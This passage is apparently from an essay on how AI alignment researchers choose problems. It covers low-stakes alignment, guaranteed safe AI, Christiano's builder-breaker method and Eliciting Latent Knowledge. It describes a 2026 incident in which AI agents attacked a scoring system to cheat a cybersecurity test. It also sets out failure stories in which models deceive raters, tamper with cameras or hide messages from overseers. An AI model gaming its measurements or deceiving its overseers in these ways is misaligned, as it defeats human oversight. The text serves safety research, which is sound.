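Kaj Sotala replied that the assumption could still draw attention to the wrong questions. AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power, looks for the one true model of its world, so it makes sense to ask what happens to "carbon" when that model changes. A real system would have many models and switch between them as needed, so it would need a reliable way to match carbon in one model with the right particles in another. Sotala expected ordinary AI researchers to solve this, since they couldn't build a general AI otherwise. If he is right, the diamond problem fails one of MIRI's tests.

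Soares replied to Cannell with an example from the 1970s, when programmers built "expert systems" from large collections of improvised rules and could have concluded that nothing better was possible. Then Judea Pearl and others worked out a theory of probabilistic models that replaced many of the rules. Cannell disputed this history, recalling that Pearl's models took over in only a few fields, such as medical diagnosis, while improvised systems dominated most others for decades. He said neural networks were finally replacing those systems in most fields, though as far as he knew most robot controllers still used improvised systems.

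Events since 2015 have supported Cannell's view of how to build capable systems. OpenAI built a model as capable as GPT-5.6 without a theory of logical uncertainty. But Soares wanted theory so that people could tell when a system is reliable, and nobody can yet do that for GPT-5.6 by analysing how it works. That need remains, though a theory of ideal reasoners may not meet it.

Daniel Dewey raised this doubt in *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work* (2017), when he led technical AI safety work at Open Philanthropy, a large funder. He thought MIRI's theories were unlikely to apply to the advanced systems people would build. He saw more promise in training systems to learn from humans how to reason and act. If the systems that matter are huge trained networks, an analysis that replaces them with an ideal reasoner may leave out whatever makes them dangerous.

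MIRI's answer was that an ideal algorithm can be useful even if nobody runs it. Nobody builds a perfect Bayesian reasoner either, but engineers use probability theory to say what a system is assuming and when it will fail. That is a good defence of theory in general, but defending logical induction in particular would require showing that engineers use its concepts in the same way. Garrabrant and colleagues suggested an experiment that would help, in which researchers choose a narrow subject and some simple traders, use gradient descent to find roughly stable prices, and see whether the result respects logical patterns. They left open whether this would work. MIRI later changed its strategy, so the strongest advocates of this procedure no longer put most of their effort into it.

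### Splitting off the part without catastrophes

Another procedure is to remove part of the real problem. Researchers often divide alignment into finding a good objective to train on ("outer alignment") and making sure that the model robustly pursues it ("inner alignment"). Christiano found both terms too vague to make good research problems, so *Low-stakes alignment* (Christiano, 2021) replaces the first with a more precise problem, which is to solve alignment for situations in which no single decision or small group of decisions matters much.

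A model that answers routine letters might be in this situation. Some of its replies will be bad, but its developers can collect them and retrain the model. The assumption rules out a model that can quickly seize resources or corrupt its own training. It also removes the need to foresee unusual inputs, because when the inputs change, the model does badly for a while and then adapts, and by assumption nothing irreversible happens in the meantime.

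Christiano also gave a formal version. Let *T* be the number of decisions, ρ the most that any single decision can matter, and *k* the number of decisions that pass before developers can use new data. The goal is for the model's total performance to fall short of an aligned model's by no more than

O(ρ*k*√*T*),

meaning at most some constant times ρ*k*√*T*. Take the constant and ρ to be 1, and *k* to be 100. Over 10,000 decisions the permitted shortfall is 10,000, or 1 per decision, so every decision could be as bad as possible. Over a million decisions it averages 0.1, and over a hundred million it averages 0.01. The guarantee becomes strong if the system runs for long enough. But if one decision could do a million times as much damage, the permitted shortfall would also be a million times as large, and the guarantee would be worthless for any realistic *T*.

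We can see why a good objective would be enough by starting with a history in which an aligned model makes every decision, and replacing its decisions with the actual model's one at a time. Each replacement makes the outcome worse by the difference in value between the two decisions, assuming that everything afterwards is aligned. The total shortfall is the sum of these differences. A perfect objective would measure them, so training on it would reduce the total shortfall.

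Christiano points out two gaps in this argument. First, gradient descent provably achieves a √*T* bound only when the loss is convex (roughly bowl-shaped), and neural network losses aren't. He expects something similar to hold anyway, because whatever gradient descent fails to find should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike. Second, nobody can calculate a decision's true value when that value depends on facts that will emerge years later. He considered the second gap the main difficulty and put off the first until someone had made progress on the second.

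To illustrate low stakes, Christiano imagines a world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. AI systems could still ruin that world gradually if people couldn't understand the steps. Assuming low stakes therefore doesn't remove the difficulty of judging what a model is doing. He expected a solution to require "knowing what the model knows", which ARC went on to study as ELK. That knowledge should also help with sudden catastrophes, since a treacherous model in some sense knows what it is doing.

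The low-stakes assumption also concerns the world in which the system acts, not the system itself. A researcher who instead assumes that the AI is trying to do what its reward function says could exploit that assumption without noticing, by proposing a training method under which it would be false. The low-stakes assumption is harder to exploit, because a method that creates new dangers violates the terms of the problem.

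A later reviewer of the essay thought existing techniques were already good enough to "declare victory" on low-stakes alignment, but gave no formal proof and didn't expect one. Retraining lets developers correct many mistakes that they can recognise, but this is weak evidence about Christiano's world of small, incomprehensible steps, where people wouldn't know what to correct.

### Working back from a guarantee

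Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, started at the other end. They want developers of dangerous systems to show that the risk of harm is below some stated level, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants must. They then ask what such a claim would require:

- A safety specification, which states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
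- A verifier, which shows that the system meets the specification according to the world model. It could produce a proof, an upper bound on the probability of a violation, or an estimate that approaches such a bound with more computation.

Each item then becomes a research problem. For example, specifying that an AI never harms anyone requires formal definitions of harm and causation. Some proposals exist, but Dalrymple and colleagues don't claim that any is adequate in general.

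Dalrymple and colleagues argue that tests can't replace these components. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got round its safeguards within a day of its release. They say that a car that drives a million miles without help probably has a failure rate below one per million miles. (Even that is generous, since a car that averages one failure per million miles has a 37% chance of driving a million miles without any.) The inference also assumes that conditions stay the same, but other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they get used to them. A deceptive model could change its behaviour once it detected that a test had ended. They use bridges as an example of what theory can do. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and better engineering theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade.

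Max Tegmark, one of the co-authors, gave a small demonstration in his talk *Provably Safe AI*. He and his collaborators trained a network to add numbers, automatically extracted a Python program that does what the network had learned, and proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, not just those in the training data. Addition has an exact specification and needs no model of the world, so the demonstration mainly concerns the verifier. Tegmark also proposed making it illegal to build artificial general intelligence without quantitative safety bounds.

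Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that the approach fails at the world model, because physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. He thinks that even with such rules, we couldn't collect accurate enough data about the starting conditions for a prover to derive strong guarantees. He adds that engineers have known about such limits for decades, and that leading advocates of verification have mostly dismissed them.

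In 2015 Soares described a 2002 experiment in which Bird and Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. One circuit it found used the tracks on the board as a radio receiver and amplified a signal from a nearby computer. Engineers who modelled everything they thought relevant would have left out radio, so they could have proved something true about their model and still been wrong about the circuit.

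Suppose a verifier proves that, according to the world model, the chance of harm is at most one in a million. If there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important, the overall bound is only about 1%. A better proof won't help until someone improves the model.

Dalrymple and colleagues partly answer this objection, since their definition doesn't require a single complete and exact model. Developers may use a set of models, or a probability distribution over them, and should where possible overestimate what might happen, as a bridge designer allows for more weight than the bridge will carry. This seems reasonable for a narrow task with known dangers. For an AI that may do almost anything, a model cautious enough to include every danger might leave no useful action that could be certified as safe. The system would then fail Christiano's requirement that a method be competitive.

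A commenter who agreed with Dickson compared the task with chip design. Chip designers have worked enormously hard to prove chips correct and deal mostly in ones and zeros, but can still formally verify only small parts of a design. Hatfield-Dodds (2024), in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, is more sympathetic. He likes formal verification and wants a varied portfolio of research, but thinks many formal verification papers claim substantially too much.

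The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has funded work on this plan through its Safeguarded AI programme, with Dalrymple as programme director. By 2026 he had become much less worried about extinction, even if there were no further progress on alignment. If he is right, guarantees matter less for preventing extinction, but people who run power plants or build medical devices would still have good reason to want them.

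### Plans that leave out the central difficulty

Soares later criticised how most of the field chooses its problems. In *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022), he predicted that an AI's abilities will at some point extend quickly to many new areas, while the good behaviour it learned in training will not. He reviewed other researchers' plans and concluded that most either assumed this wouldn't happen or left the problem for someone else to solve.

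Low-stakes alignment is open to this criticism because it sets aside the situation Soares fears, in which a model changes faster than its developers can retrain it. The kind of guarantee Dalrymple wants would cover this sudden change, whatever the network had learned, but only if the world model described what a much more capable system could do. Building such a world model may be no easier than solving the original problem.

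Some researchers reject the prediction. Garriga-Alonso, for instance, expects AI to keep improving smoothly enough for developers to learn from failures. That is a good answer for someone working on the most likely case, but a worst-case researcher can use it only if a sudden change is implausible, and hardly anyone claims that.

Christiano's reasons for choosing low stakes provide a better answer. The smaller problem is no harder than the full one, so a researcher who gets stuck on it would probably have got stuck on the full one too, and is at least stuck on something easier. Christiano also knew how to define the smaller problem, but couldn't yet say precisely what handling catastrophes would mean. And people who reject every idea that doesn't solve the whole problem may never start. These reasons justify starting with the smaller problem as long as somebody returns to the part left out,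 but they would be poor reasons for the whole field to stay there.

John Wentworth thinks that much of the field has done something like this. In *The Field of AI Alignment: A Postmortem, and What To Do About It* (2024), he compares alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. On his account, researchers can end up doing this without being dishonest. Newcomers find the central problems too hard, move to something more manageable and convince themselves that it will help. They then publish results, which attract money and recruits to the same easy problems.

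MIRI's procedure gives some protection against the streetlight effect, since its researchers look for what they can't solve before they ask what they can work on. Someone who starts with the available tools and looks for a safety argument afterwards lacks that protection. But MIRI also tests problems for tractability, and Beth tells Alfonso to take the next tractable-looking problem that confuses him. A mathematician can choose a theorem because it is comfortable to work on, just as an engineer can choose a benchmark for that reason.

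Choosing a problem because it is tractable can be reasonable. Researchers can't make progress on a problem they have no way to approach, and work on an easier problem sometimes produces tools for a harder one. Shannon's work on solving chess for an imaginary computer was worthwhile, for example. This defence depends on the tools applying to the harder problem, so researchers who rely on it should be able to say which tool they expect to get and where they will use it.

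### Questions to ask of a candidate problem

These disputes suggest some questions to put to a proposed problem before anyone spends years on it:

1. If someone solved it tomorrow, what could anybody do that they can't do now? A good objective for low-stakes decisions would give developers something to train on. Logical induction has a much less definite next step.
2. Is the simplified version still confusing? If it has a quick solution, the difficulty was probably in whatever the researcher removed, and that should become a new requirement.
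3. Does the simplifying assumption describe the world, or does it assume that the AI already has the property we want?
4. Which difficulty does the problem leave out, who will work on it, and would a solution to this part still hold once they put it back?
5. Will ordinary AI research produce the answer anyway? Sotala thought so of the diamond problem, although Soares had chosen it partly because he expected the opposite.
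6. Would the researcher have chosen the problem if it had suited their skills less well? If not, someone with different skills should check the argument that it matters.

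## Proposing algorithms and looking for ways they fail

Worst-case researchers need methods that work for networks nobody has built yet, so they can't just train a model and see whether a measurement improves, as someone with a direct empirical target can. Christiano described his approach in *My research methodology*. He thinks of an alignment algorithm, then tries to tell a plausible story about how it leads to egregious misalignment. If he finds one, he either changes the algorithm or looks for a mistake in the story. ARC later described this as a game between a "builder", who proposes algorithms, and a "breaker", who tries to defeat them.

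### How the search works

The search starts from an "unaligned benchmark", a way of training a capable AI without any special protection against misalignment. A competitive proposal has to come close to the benchmark in cost and performance. Christiano rejects a proposal if he can tell a plausible story in which it is either egregiously misaligned or uncompetitive. What he does next depends on the state of the search:

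1. If he knows no failure story for a family of algorithms, he looks for one that would defeat the whole family.
2. If he can't find one, he fills in more details of the algorithm, because a concrete algorithm is easier to attack than a vague one.
3. If every algorithm he knows looks doomed, he goes back to the failure stories and tries to design an algorithm that copes with the difficulties in them.
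4. If he has no new ideas for algorithms, he fills in more details of the stories. When a story turns out to contradict itself, or something he knows about the world, he drops it and reconsiders the algorithms it had ruled out.
5. He may also add an explicit assumption about the world and drop the stories that violate it. His example is the "strategy-stealing assumption", which is roughly that humans with aligned AI could copy any strategy a misaligned AI of similar ability might use to gain influence.

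A commenter compared this loop to techniques that programming-language researchers use to generate programs automatically. Nobody can check an algorithm against every plausible world, so the loop replaces that check with two easier tasks. The builder looks for an algorithm that works in the few bad worlds listed so far, then the breaker looks for one new world where that algorithm fails and adds it to the list.

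Christiano would count two outcomes as success. One is a precise algorithm for which nobody can tell a failure story. Developers could then implement and test it. The other is a general account of why alignment is hard, such as a simple situation in which egregious misalignment seems inevitable. People would then know which extra facts about the world a working method has to rely on.

In 2021 Christiano put the chance of finding an algorithm with no plausible failure story at 25–50%. (The 10% he gave ARC in 2026 is a separate estimate, of the chance that it will reach its most ambitious goals in time.) Much of his optimism came from intuition, but he also argued that people in mathematics and theoretical computer science surprisingly often either solve a problem or come to understand why they can't. Researchers haven't settled P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with quickly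 checkable answers can also be solved quickly, but they have learned something about why a proof is so hard to find. The comparison with alignment is weakened by the fact that those fields usually start from a precise statement of the problem, which alignment lacks. Christiano named this as a big reason for scepticism, and called feasibility one of his main concerns about his own approach.

He wanted people to do applied work in parallel with theory rather than wait for the theory. He thought there was perhaps a 50% chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and that only empirical work would matter. Experiments might also reveal facts that make alignment easier, or dangers that nobody had imagined. And an algorithm that looked good on paper would still need a lot of engineering. For example, theorists might show that the aligned version needs only a bounded amount more resources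 than the benchmark, but developers would have to measure whether it needs 1.01 times as much or 101 times. Even if the theory succeeded, he expected applied work to outweigh it by orders of magnitude in the end.

### Christiano's three examples

His simplest example relies on human feedback. A model learns to predict what a set of cameras will show after any sequence of actions. People watch the predicted videos and rate them, and another model learns to predict the ratings. The AI then searches for the actions whose predicted video should get the highest rating.

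In the failure story, the predictive model captures more about how the world works than the raters understand. Under some plans, the AI would gain influence in ways the raters can't follow, then use it to make the cameras show convincing but false events. Those events can look much better than anything the AI could really bring about, so the search selects one of those plans.

Christiano tests a story like this by adding details, such as how the AI could gain from deceiving its raters. In one of his examples, an agent corrupts the benchmarks for the computing cluster it should be designing. He wasn't sure anything like this would happen, though he thought it pretty likely eventually. But he could find no contradiction between the story and what he knew about the world, and that was enough for him to reject human feedback as a worst-case solution.

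Something similar happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test of their cybersecurity skills. In OpenAI's early account, as The Decoder reported it, the agents broke in to steal the test's solutions. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra, Hjalmar Wijk and Ryan Greenblatt, found a different motive. According to Greenblatt's post of the same title (2026), the agents already had a way to cheat and spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) describes the attack as part of their research into the scoring system. Like the AI in Christiano's story, they targeted the measurement instead of doing the task. But in his story the raters never find out, whereas people discovered this attack and could study what the agents had written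 to each other. The incident therefore makes the corrupted benchmark much easier to believe, but it is weaker evidence for deception that humans can't detect. Even so, the investigators relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models that had taken part, and weren't confident that they would have noticed if it had lied to them.

An obvious way to improve human feedback is to give the raters AI assistants, which could point out consequences of a plan that they had missed. In iterated amplification, people use AI assistants to help train better assistants, then use those to help train even better ones. The hope is to break every hard judgement into pieces small enough for someone to check.

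Christiano's failure story for amplification concerns knowledge that can't be broken into pieces. Suppose an AI has used gradient descent on a huge amount of video to find a very good model of the physical world. It can predict what the cameras will show and also events they don't show, such as which code a computer is running. Finding this model took far more computation than the AI can do when it answers a question, and the intermediate results are too numerous and complex to store in its weights. So no assistant can take a person through the reasons for trusting the model. Developers will be uncompetitive if they refuse to use it, but if they do use it they face the original problem again, because an off-screen computer might be hacking the cameras and amplification gives them no way to find out.

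Imitative generalisation is meant to deal with this. Developers would search only among models of the world that a person can understand, perhaps with help from assistants. They would pick one that the person finds plausible and can use to predict the videos. Someone who understands the model well enough to predict a video should also be able to tell whether anyone has hacked the camera.

This time Christiano imagined an AI that models the world as atoms. In this example, the video data is easy to read off the simulation, for instance from the memory of the simulated computer that stores it. To predict the video, a person would need all the facts about the atoms, but wouldn't need to know which atoms make up a camera or a human being. The search favours models that were probable to begin with and that predict well. Each extra fact about cameras or humans makes a model longer, and so less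 probable, without improving its predictions. The search therefore leaves those facts out, and the person learns to predict the video without learning what is going on in the room.

This story turned out to be impossible, because the computer running the simulation is part of the world and can't simulate itself in full detail. Christiano felt some relief until he saw a way to repair the story. An AI might use shortcuts for some parts of the world and still think in terms that are lower-level than ours, or just alien to us. The computer then doesn't have to simulate itself in full detail, but the person still can't connect the model to anything they care about. He judged that the repaired story could probably happen and went back to improving imitative generalisation.

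The episode shows that the test can rule out a failure story by adding details to it. The original story failed because a computer clearly can't simulate itself atom by atom. But the repaired story, about an AI that thinks in "alien" terms, is vaguer, and it is much harder to say what would refute it.

### The diamond in the vault

In December 2021 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) applied the method to the difficulty that had caused imitative generalisation to fail. *ARC's first technical report*, a short announcement, described the core of the problem as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an AI that protects a diamond.

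The diamond sits in a vault with a camera and many sensors and defences, which are too complicated for the owner to operate. The AI has a predictor that takes a possible sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show. The AI chooses actions whose predicted video should look good to people. This is the human-feedback algorithm again, so it has the same weakness. The video may look perfect even if the AI's actions replace the diamond with a fake or let a thief put a picture in front of the camera.

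The owner could install more cameras, but Christiano and colleagues would rather people ask the AI than depend on outwitting it. If the predictor correctly foresees that the camera will go on showing a diamond because someone has put up a picture, in some sense it "knows" about the picture. The researchers therefore add a second output, the "reporter", which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" ELK is the problem of training the reporter to answer honestly.

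The obvious training method uses questions that people can answer with confidence, in the hope that the reporter will also be honest about harder ones. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this could produce. The "direct translator" works out what the predictor knows and puts it into human terms. The "human simulator" works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions. Their answers differ only where people would be wrong:

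| What happens | What a person believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond is safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes it in full view | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it behind an obvious picture | Stolen | Stolen | Stolen |
| A thief takes it, and nobody could detect the tampering | Safe | Stolen | Safe |

People can label the cases in the top three rows correctly, so developers can train on them. The direct translator and the human simulator both get these cases right, so the data doesn't favour the direct translator. If people mislabel a few examples, the human simulator will score higher than the direct translator because it copies their mistakes. Developers can't train on the last row, which is the case that matters, because they would wrongly label it "safe".

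To make this precise, Christiano and colleagues assume that the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with arrows showing which depend on which, used to calculate how likely each value is given some observations. The person has a different Bayes net. It might contain a variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "out of the country", while the predictor's has a variable for what occupies each point in space. A direct translator would search the points for the diamond and report the matching value of the person's variable. A human simulator would need only the actions and the video to calculate what the person would conclude from them.

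To win, the breaker needs a case in which the reporter gives a clearly wrong answer to a question about something concrete, and the model understands the question and knows the right answer. Borderline cases don't count. Christiano and colleagues argue that they don't yet need a formal definition of "know", because every proposal so far fails in cases where nobody would doubt that the model knew. The builder's solution must take only slightly more computation than training the benchmark.

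### Proposals and their counterexamples

One proposal is to get labels from someone who knows more than the people watching the video. This person operates the vault, tries to fool the viewers, and then reports what really happened. Suppose the camera has a hundred weaknesses that a human could think of, and the operator exploits number 9. An observer who thinks only of numbers 12, 17 and 90 will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that simulates the observer will get the answer wrong, while the direct translator will get it right.

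The breaker answers with a better simulator, which checks all hundred weaknesses. It does as well as the direct translator on everything a human operator can devise, but fails later, when the AI exploits some fact about transistors that no human knows. The builder might then use AI assistants to teach people such facts. But gradient descent may learn them with far fewer resources than anything resembling science would need. For example, a network that predicts how proteins fold could take far less compute to train than one that can also explain why they fold that way. Teaching people everything the AI knows might then take far more resources than training the AI, making the method uncompetitive.

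Better labels didn't seem to be enough, so Christiano and colleagues also looked for ways to penalise the human simulator for how it works. Developers could penalise complexity, because the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning, whereas a direct translator is more like a dictionary. This can fail with a large predictor, because the dictionary grows with the predictor while the human model stays the same size. Suppose the human model has 10 units of complexity and the dictionary for a small predictor has 1. If a predictor with many more layers of abstraction needs a dictionary a hundred times as long, the translator has 100 units to the simulator's 10, and the penalty favours the dishonest simulator.

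A subtler idea uses the order of the predictor's calculations, which end with the video. The direct translator can report a theft as soon as the predictor has calculated that one occurs, but the human simulator seems to need the video first. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for using results the predictor calculates late.

The breaker imagines a robber who tampers with the camera before deciding whether to steal the diamond. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, even though the robber may still take it. A dishonest reporter can stop there and answer "safe", while an honest one has to go on to work out whether the diamond is stolen. In this case the penalty rewards the dishonesty it was supposed to prevent.

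None of the report's proposals solved ELK in the worst case. Christiano and colleagues thought several of them had made the breaker's task harder, and they no longer knew whether a fundamental difficulty remained or only technical ones. Christiano put the chance that ELK is solvable in the worst case at perhaps 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%. All three hoped by the end of 2022 to be much closer to a solution or to see clearly why the problem is hard.

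### The 2022 contest

ARC also invited other people to play the builder. It received 197 proposals between January and February 2022, according to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000, averaging about $7,800, and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. Jacob Hilton, one of the winners, later joined ARC.

ARC gave prizes for ELK proposals that it thought overcame every counterexample it had listed so far. It then described new counterexamples that defeated them, so winning a prize didn't mean that someone had solved ELK.

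The largest group of winners wanted to train the reporter to be useful to another AI. A human simulator tells the other AI only what a person could have concluded from the video, whereas honest answers should contain extra information about what the predictor knows. ARC's easiest counterexample was a reporter that encodes the extra information in its choice of words. Several entrants had anticipated this and restricted the reporter to short, mutually consistent answers. ARC replied that the reporter could still encode messages in facts that the video leaves open, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. A developer could ban questions about the moon, but the video can also leave open whether someone has tampered with the camera.

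Sam Marks won a prize for proposing that developers penalise a reporter whose answers change a lot when the predictor's internal state changes only a little. In a series of imagined thefts, a robber puts up a fake picture faster each time, until on the tenth attempt it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so the direct translator gives almost the same answers about both, while the human simulator suddenly switches from "stolen" to "safe". ARC's counterexample was a predictor that stores its knowledge as a list of sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes a sentence but greatly changes the world it describes, so an honest reporter's answers would also have to change suddenly.

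Other winners proposed training a sequence of reporters for gradually more capable predictors. ARC noted that many machine learning researchers hope for something like this, because a model that becomes honest early in training might need only small updates to stay honest. The breaker answers that a predictor may acquire a completely new way of predicting the world that at first has little influence on its output. An honest reporter would then need a new dictionary, and it might be simpler to add a human simulator for that part.

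The entries contained several perspectives, tricks and counterexamples that were new to ARC, but most entrants explored approaches it had already considered. This could mean that people have nearly exhausted the obvious ideas, or that the entrants were thinking along the same lines because they had all read the same report. ARC admitted that it made many fuzzy judgements and applied slightly different standards in the two halves of the contest, so the results are only a rough guide to which ideas were best.

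### Are the imagined models too simple?

Christiano thinks researchers can learn from stories in which a neural network is a tidy Bayes net or a simulation of atoms, though no one expects real networks to be like that and many people doubt that such stories teach much. He argues that a powerful network's reasoning will be messy but will probably include steps that resemble logical deduction, updating on evidence and modelling physics. He hasn't seen an alignment method that works because a model is complicated, so he expects a method that fails on simple reasoning to fail on complex reasoning too. Developers are less likely to understand every part of a bigger, messier network, though they are more likely to find some part they understand.

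This is a good argument for wanting a method that handles simple cases, but a less convincing one for discarding every method that doesn't. Gradient descent might favour honest reporters in real networks for reasons that are missing from the toy cases, and the builder–breaker method would reject a technique that depended on them. Christiano accepts that working on the worst case means rejecting such techniques, but a company deciding how to train its next model has less reason to reject them.

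### What counts as a plausible story?

Theoretical computer scientists also look for worst cases, such as a graph on which an algorithm runs slowly. An alignment researcher can't describe a whole world the way a theorist can write out a whole graph. Christiano admits that this difference is real and that theorists have a better-grounded sense of what counts as a hard case than he does, but he thinks the difference is usually one of degree. A theorist may say only that a graph has two dense clusters joined by two edges, knowing that they could fill in the rest. Christiano can often do the same with the parts of a failure story that matter, for instance by specifying the formal language in which an imagined model reasons and the order in which it searches for proofs.

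He also points out that modern cryptography began with informal stories about how someone could learn something about your secret. These only gradually became definitions such as semantic security, which means roughly that an encrypted message doesn't help an attacker work out anything about its contents.

The ELK rules make plausibility less of a problem because the breaker can use only unambiguous failures and the builder can ask for more details at any time. If the breaker can't supply them, Christiano and colleagues take it as a sign that they trusted their intuitions too far. The rules work well for a question about a diamond, but egregious misalignment in general involves many more facts about the world, so two careful researchers could still disagree about whether a story like the one about alien concepts is plausible.

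Rohin Shah liked the general method but asked how to tell when a failure story is good enough to end a line of work. His example was amplification. Years earlier, people had pointed out that amplification would struggle to translate between two languages if the humans involved knew only one of them. Shah saw the later story about off-screen events as mostly a clearer and more general form of the same objection, so he asked why Christiano changed course only after the later version.

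Christiano answered that, with his low bar for plausibility, he could almost always tell a story in which amplification fails. Until mid-2017 he still thought that something like amplification might work without too many big changes. His views on the theory changed slowly because he had moved into applied work in 2016, but by early 2018 he had decided that amplification needed something fundamentally new. He also saw no clear line between a big change to an algorithm and a new algorithm. His history suggests that researchers can use the method to find a problem with a proposal, but not to decide whether to repair or abandon it.

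Shah also noticed that a breaker could use the same story against any algorithm, in which developers overlook some situation, the model has learned a rule that fails there, and disaster follows. Christiano said that he starts from stories like this but then asks what the rule is and why its failure would lead the model to kill people. He can't specify a billion parameters one by one, so he adds details until the story breaks down or seems plausible enough. Shah replied that they didn't really disagree, but that the method needed judgement he didn't think he could reproduce. The ELK contest gives some reason to think that other people can learn it, because entrants came up with counterexamples that ARC hadn't seen, although ARC still decided which counterexamples counted.

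### Is egregious misalignment strange?

Christiano's essay originally described egregious misalignment as "an extreme and somewhat strange failure mode" that people should be able to avoid. Yudkowsky objected that it is the default result of optimising for almost anything, such as paperclips. He worried that a newcomer at an AI company would think it happens only to people who add unusual code to their model. He said that nobody can yet write down a simple training scheme that avoids it.

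Christiano changed the wording but stood by what he had meant. He compared egregious misalignment to opening a compressed file and finding that your computer has started recording your keystrokes and sending them to a stranger. That would be strange and extreme behaviour, and well-written software should prevent it whatever the file contains, but in another sense it is what happens by default if nobody takes precautions. He also said that something can be the default result of optimising for almost anything without being the default result of people's actual attempts to build useful AI.

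Another commenter supported this with the example of bridges. Most possible designs would fall down, but you could reliably make money by betting that real bridges will stay up once finished. Someone replied that this depends on somebody knowing how to design a bridge that stands, and that nobody knows how to do the equivalent for AI.

Christiano attributed much of his disagreement with Yudkowsky to a different question, whether developers could improvise for long enough that early AI systems would completely change the situation. He thought this far more likely than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky's objection still matters for judging the method, because Christiano based his 25–50% estimate partly on a feeling that people who know what they are doing must be able to avoid such a weird failure. If strong optimisation normally produces this failure, his feeling is weak evidence that they can avoid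 it.

### Proofs that miss real attacks

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has worked on cryptography, drew the opposite lesson from Christiano's precedent of cryptography. Cryptographers have exact definitions and formal proofs, yet attackers have broken systems that came with security proofs. Dai asked why this hadn't made Christiano a lot more pessimistic about alignment, as it had made him, and what Christiano would do if comparable proofs weren't feasible for AI.

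A security proof covers only the attacks its authors included in their model. For example, they might prove that nobody can recover a key from the encrypted messages, but not consider an attacker who measures how long the computer takes to encrypt them. A search for failure stories has a similar weakness, because researchers may all overlook the same possibility.

Christiano doubted such gaps are hard to find. In his experience, theorists can easily describe attacks that a proof doesn't rule out, and engineers leave systems open to them because security isn't a priority. He expected people had described the attacks on Dai's examples before anyone built the systems. He made a similar guess about SSH, a widely used protocol for logging in to remote computers, after skimming a paper that analysed its security. He would also want more than theoretical arguments before anyone used an alignment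 method where failure could be catastrophic. He would want testers to try to make the system fail, and developers to change its training in the worst-seeming ways that still met the safety argument's conditions.

Neither of them worked through actual cases in detail, and Christiano said he might become more pessimistic if he did. Someone could settle part of the dispute by collecting broken proofs and checking how often a theorist had described the attack in advance. Even if Christiano is right, his explanation is not very reassuring, because if engineers released systems that were open to attacks theorists already knew about, AI developers could also release a model despite a known failure story.

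## Turning an informal target into a testable one

ARC's 2022 contest didn't solve ELK, and nobody could easily measure how close an idea had come. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* describes ELK as making philosophical sense but reports trouble imagining experiments on it that would run on current models. Over the next three years, ARC narrowed its question to whether an algorithm that is given a network's weights can estimate the network's average output at least as accurately as running the network on random inputs, using the same amount of computing. Researchers can test this for any particular kind of network by writing an estimation algorithm and comparing its error with that of random sampling.

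### Good results for the wrong reason

Later in 2022 ARC proposed mechanistic anomaly detection, which avoids having to define what a model "knows". In the vault example, the video normally looks good because the diamond is there, but a thief's picture would make it look good for another reason. If developers had an explanation of why the video looks good during training, they could flag any case where it looks good but the explanation doesn't account for it, even if no human could recognise the tampering.

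The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) outlines how to train against such flags. Developers build a detector *C* that outputs 1 if the result looks catastrophic and 0 otherwise. A second detector, *A*, outputs 1 if *C* gives 0 for an unusual reason. They then train the model *M* to minimise the average, over inputs *x*, of

max{*C*(*M*(*x*)), *A*(*x*)}.

A disaster that fools *C* still counts against the model if *A* catches it. This requires *C* to be so good that the model can fool it only on purpose. If the model often fooled *C* by accident during training, accidental fooling would become one of the usual reasons for a good result, and *A* would stop flagging it.

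The new question was about causes instead of knowledge, but the Alignment Research Center (ARC) still couldn't define a "reason". One of its researchers conceded in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) that nobody had turned the idea into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. ARC has mostly put the idea aside while it tries to explain why models perform well at all.

### Assuming independence until someone finds a connection

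ARC also needed a way to write explanations down. Formal proofs were impractical, since nobody can prove much about what a large network does. In *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022), ARC proposed a looser kind of reasoning, in which one assumes two quantities are unrelated until someone points out a connection.

Suppose *x*₁, *x*₂ and *x*₃ are fair coin flips, each 0 or 1, and a circuit outputs 1 if "*x*₁ and *x*₂" and "*x*₂ and *x*₃" are both true. Each condition has probability 1/4, so if we presume that they are independent, we get 1/4 × 1/4 = 1/16. But *x*₂ appears in both conditions. Once someone points this out, we can see that the circuit outputs 1 only if all three flips are 1, which has probability 1/8.

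ARC calls this kind of reasoning a heuristic argument. The first answer was wrong, but one extra fact was enough to correct it. An explanation of a real network would contain a huge number of such facts. ARC expects it might be as large as the network and just as unreadable, so an algorithm, rather than a person, would have to use it. Most interpretability researchers, by contrast, want at least a partial explanation that humans can understand.

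An explanation was now an input to an algorithm that produced a number, which researchers could compare with the true value. ARC still had no standard for how close the number needed to be.

### Failures too rare to sample

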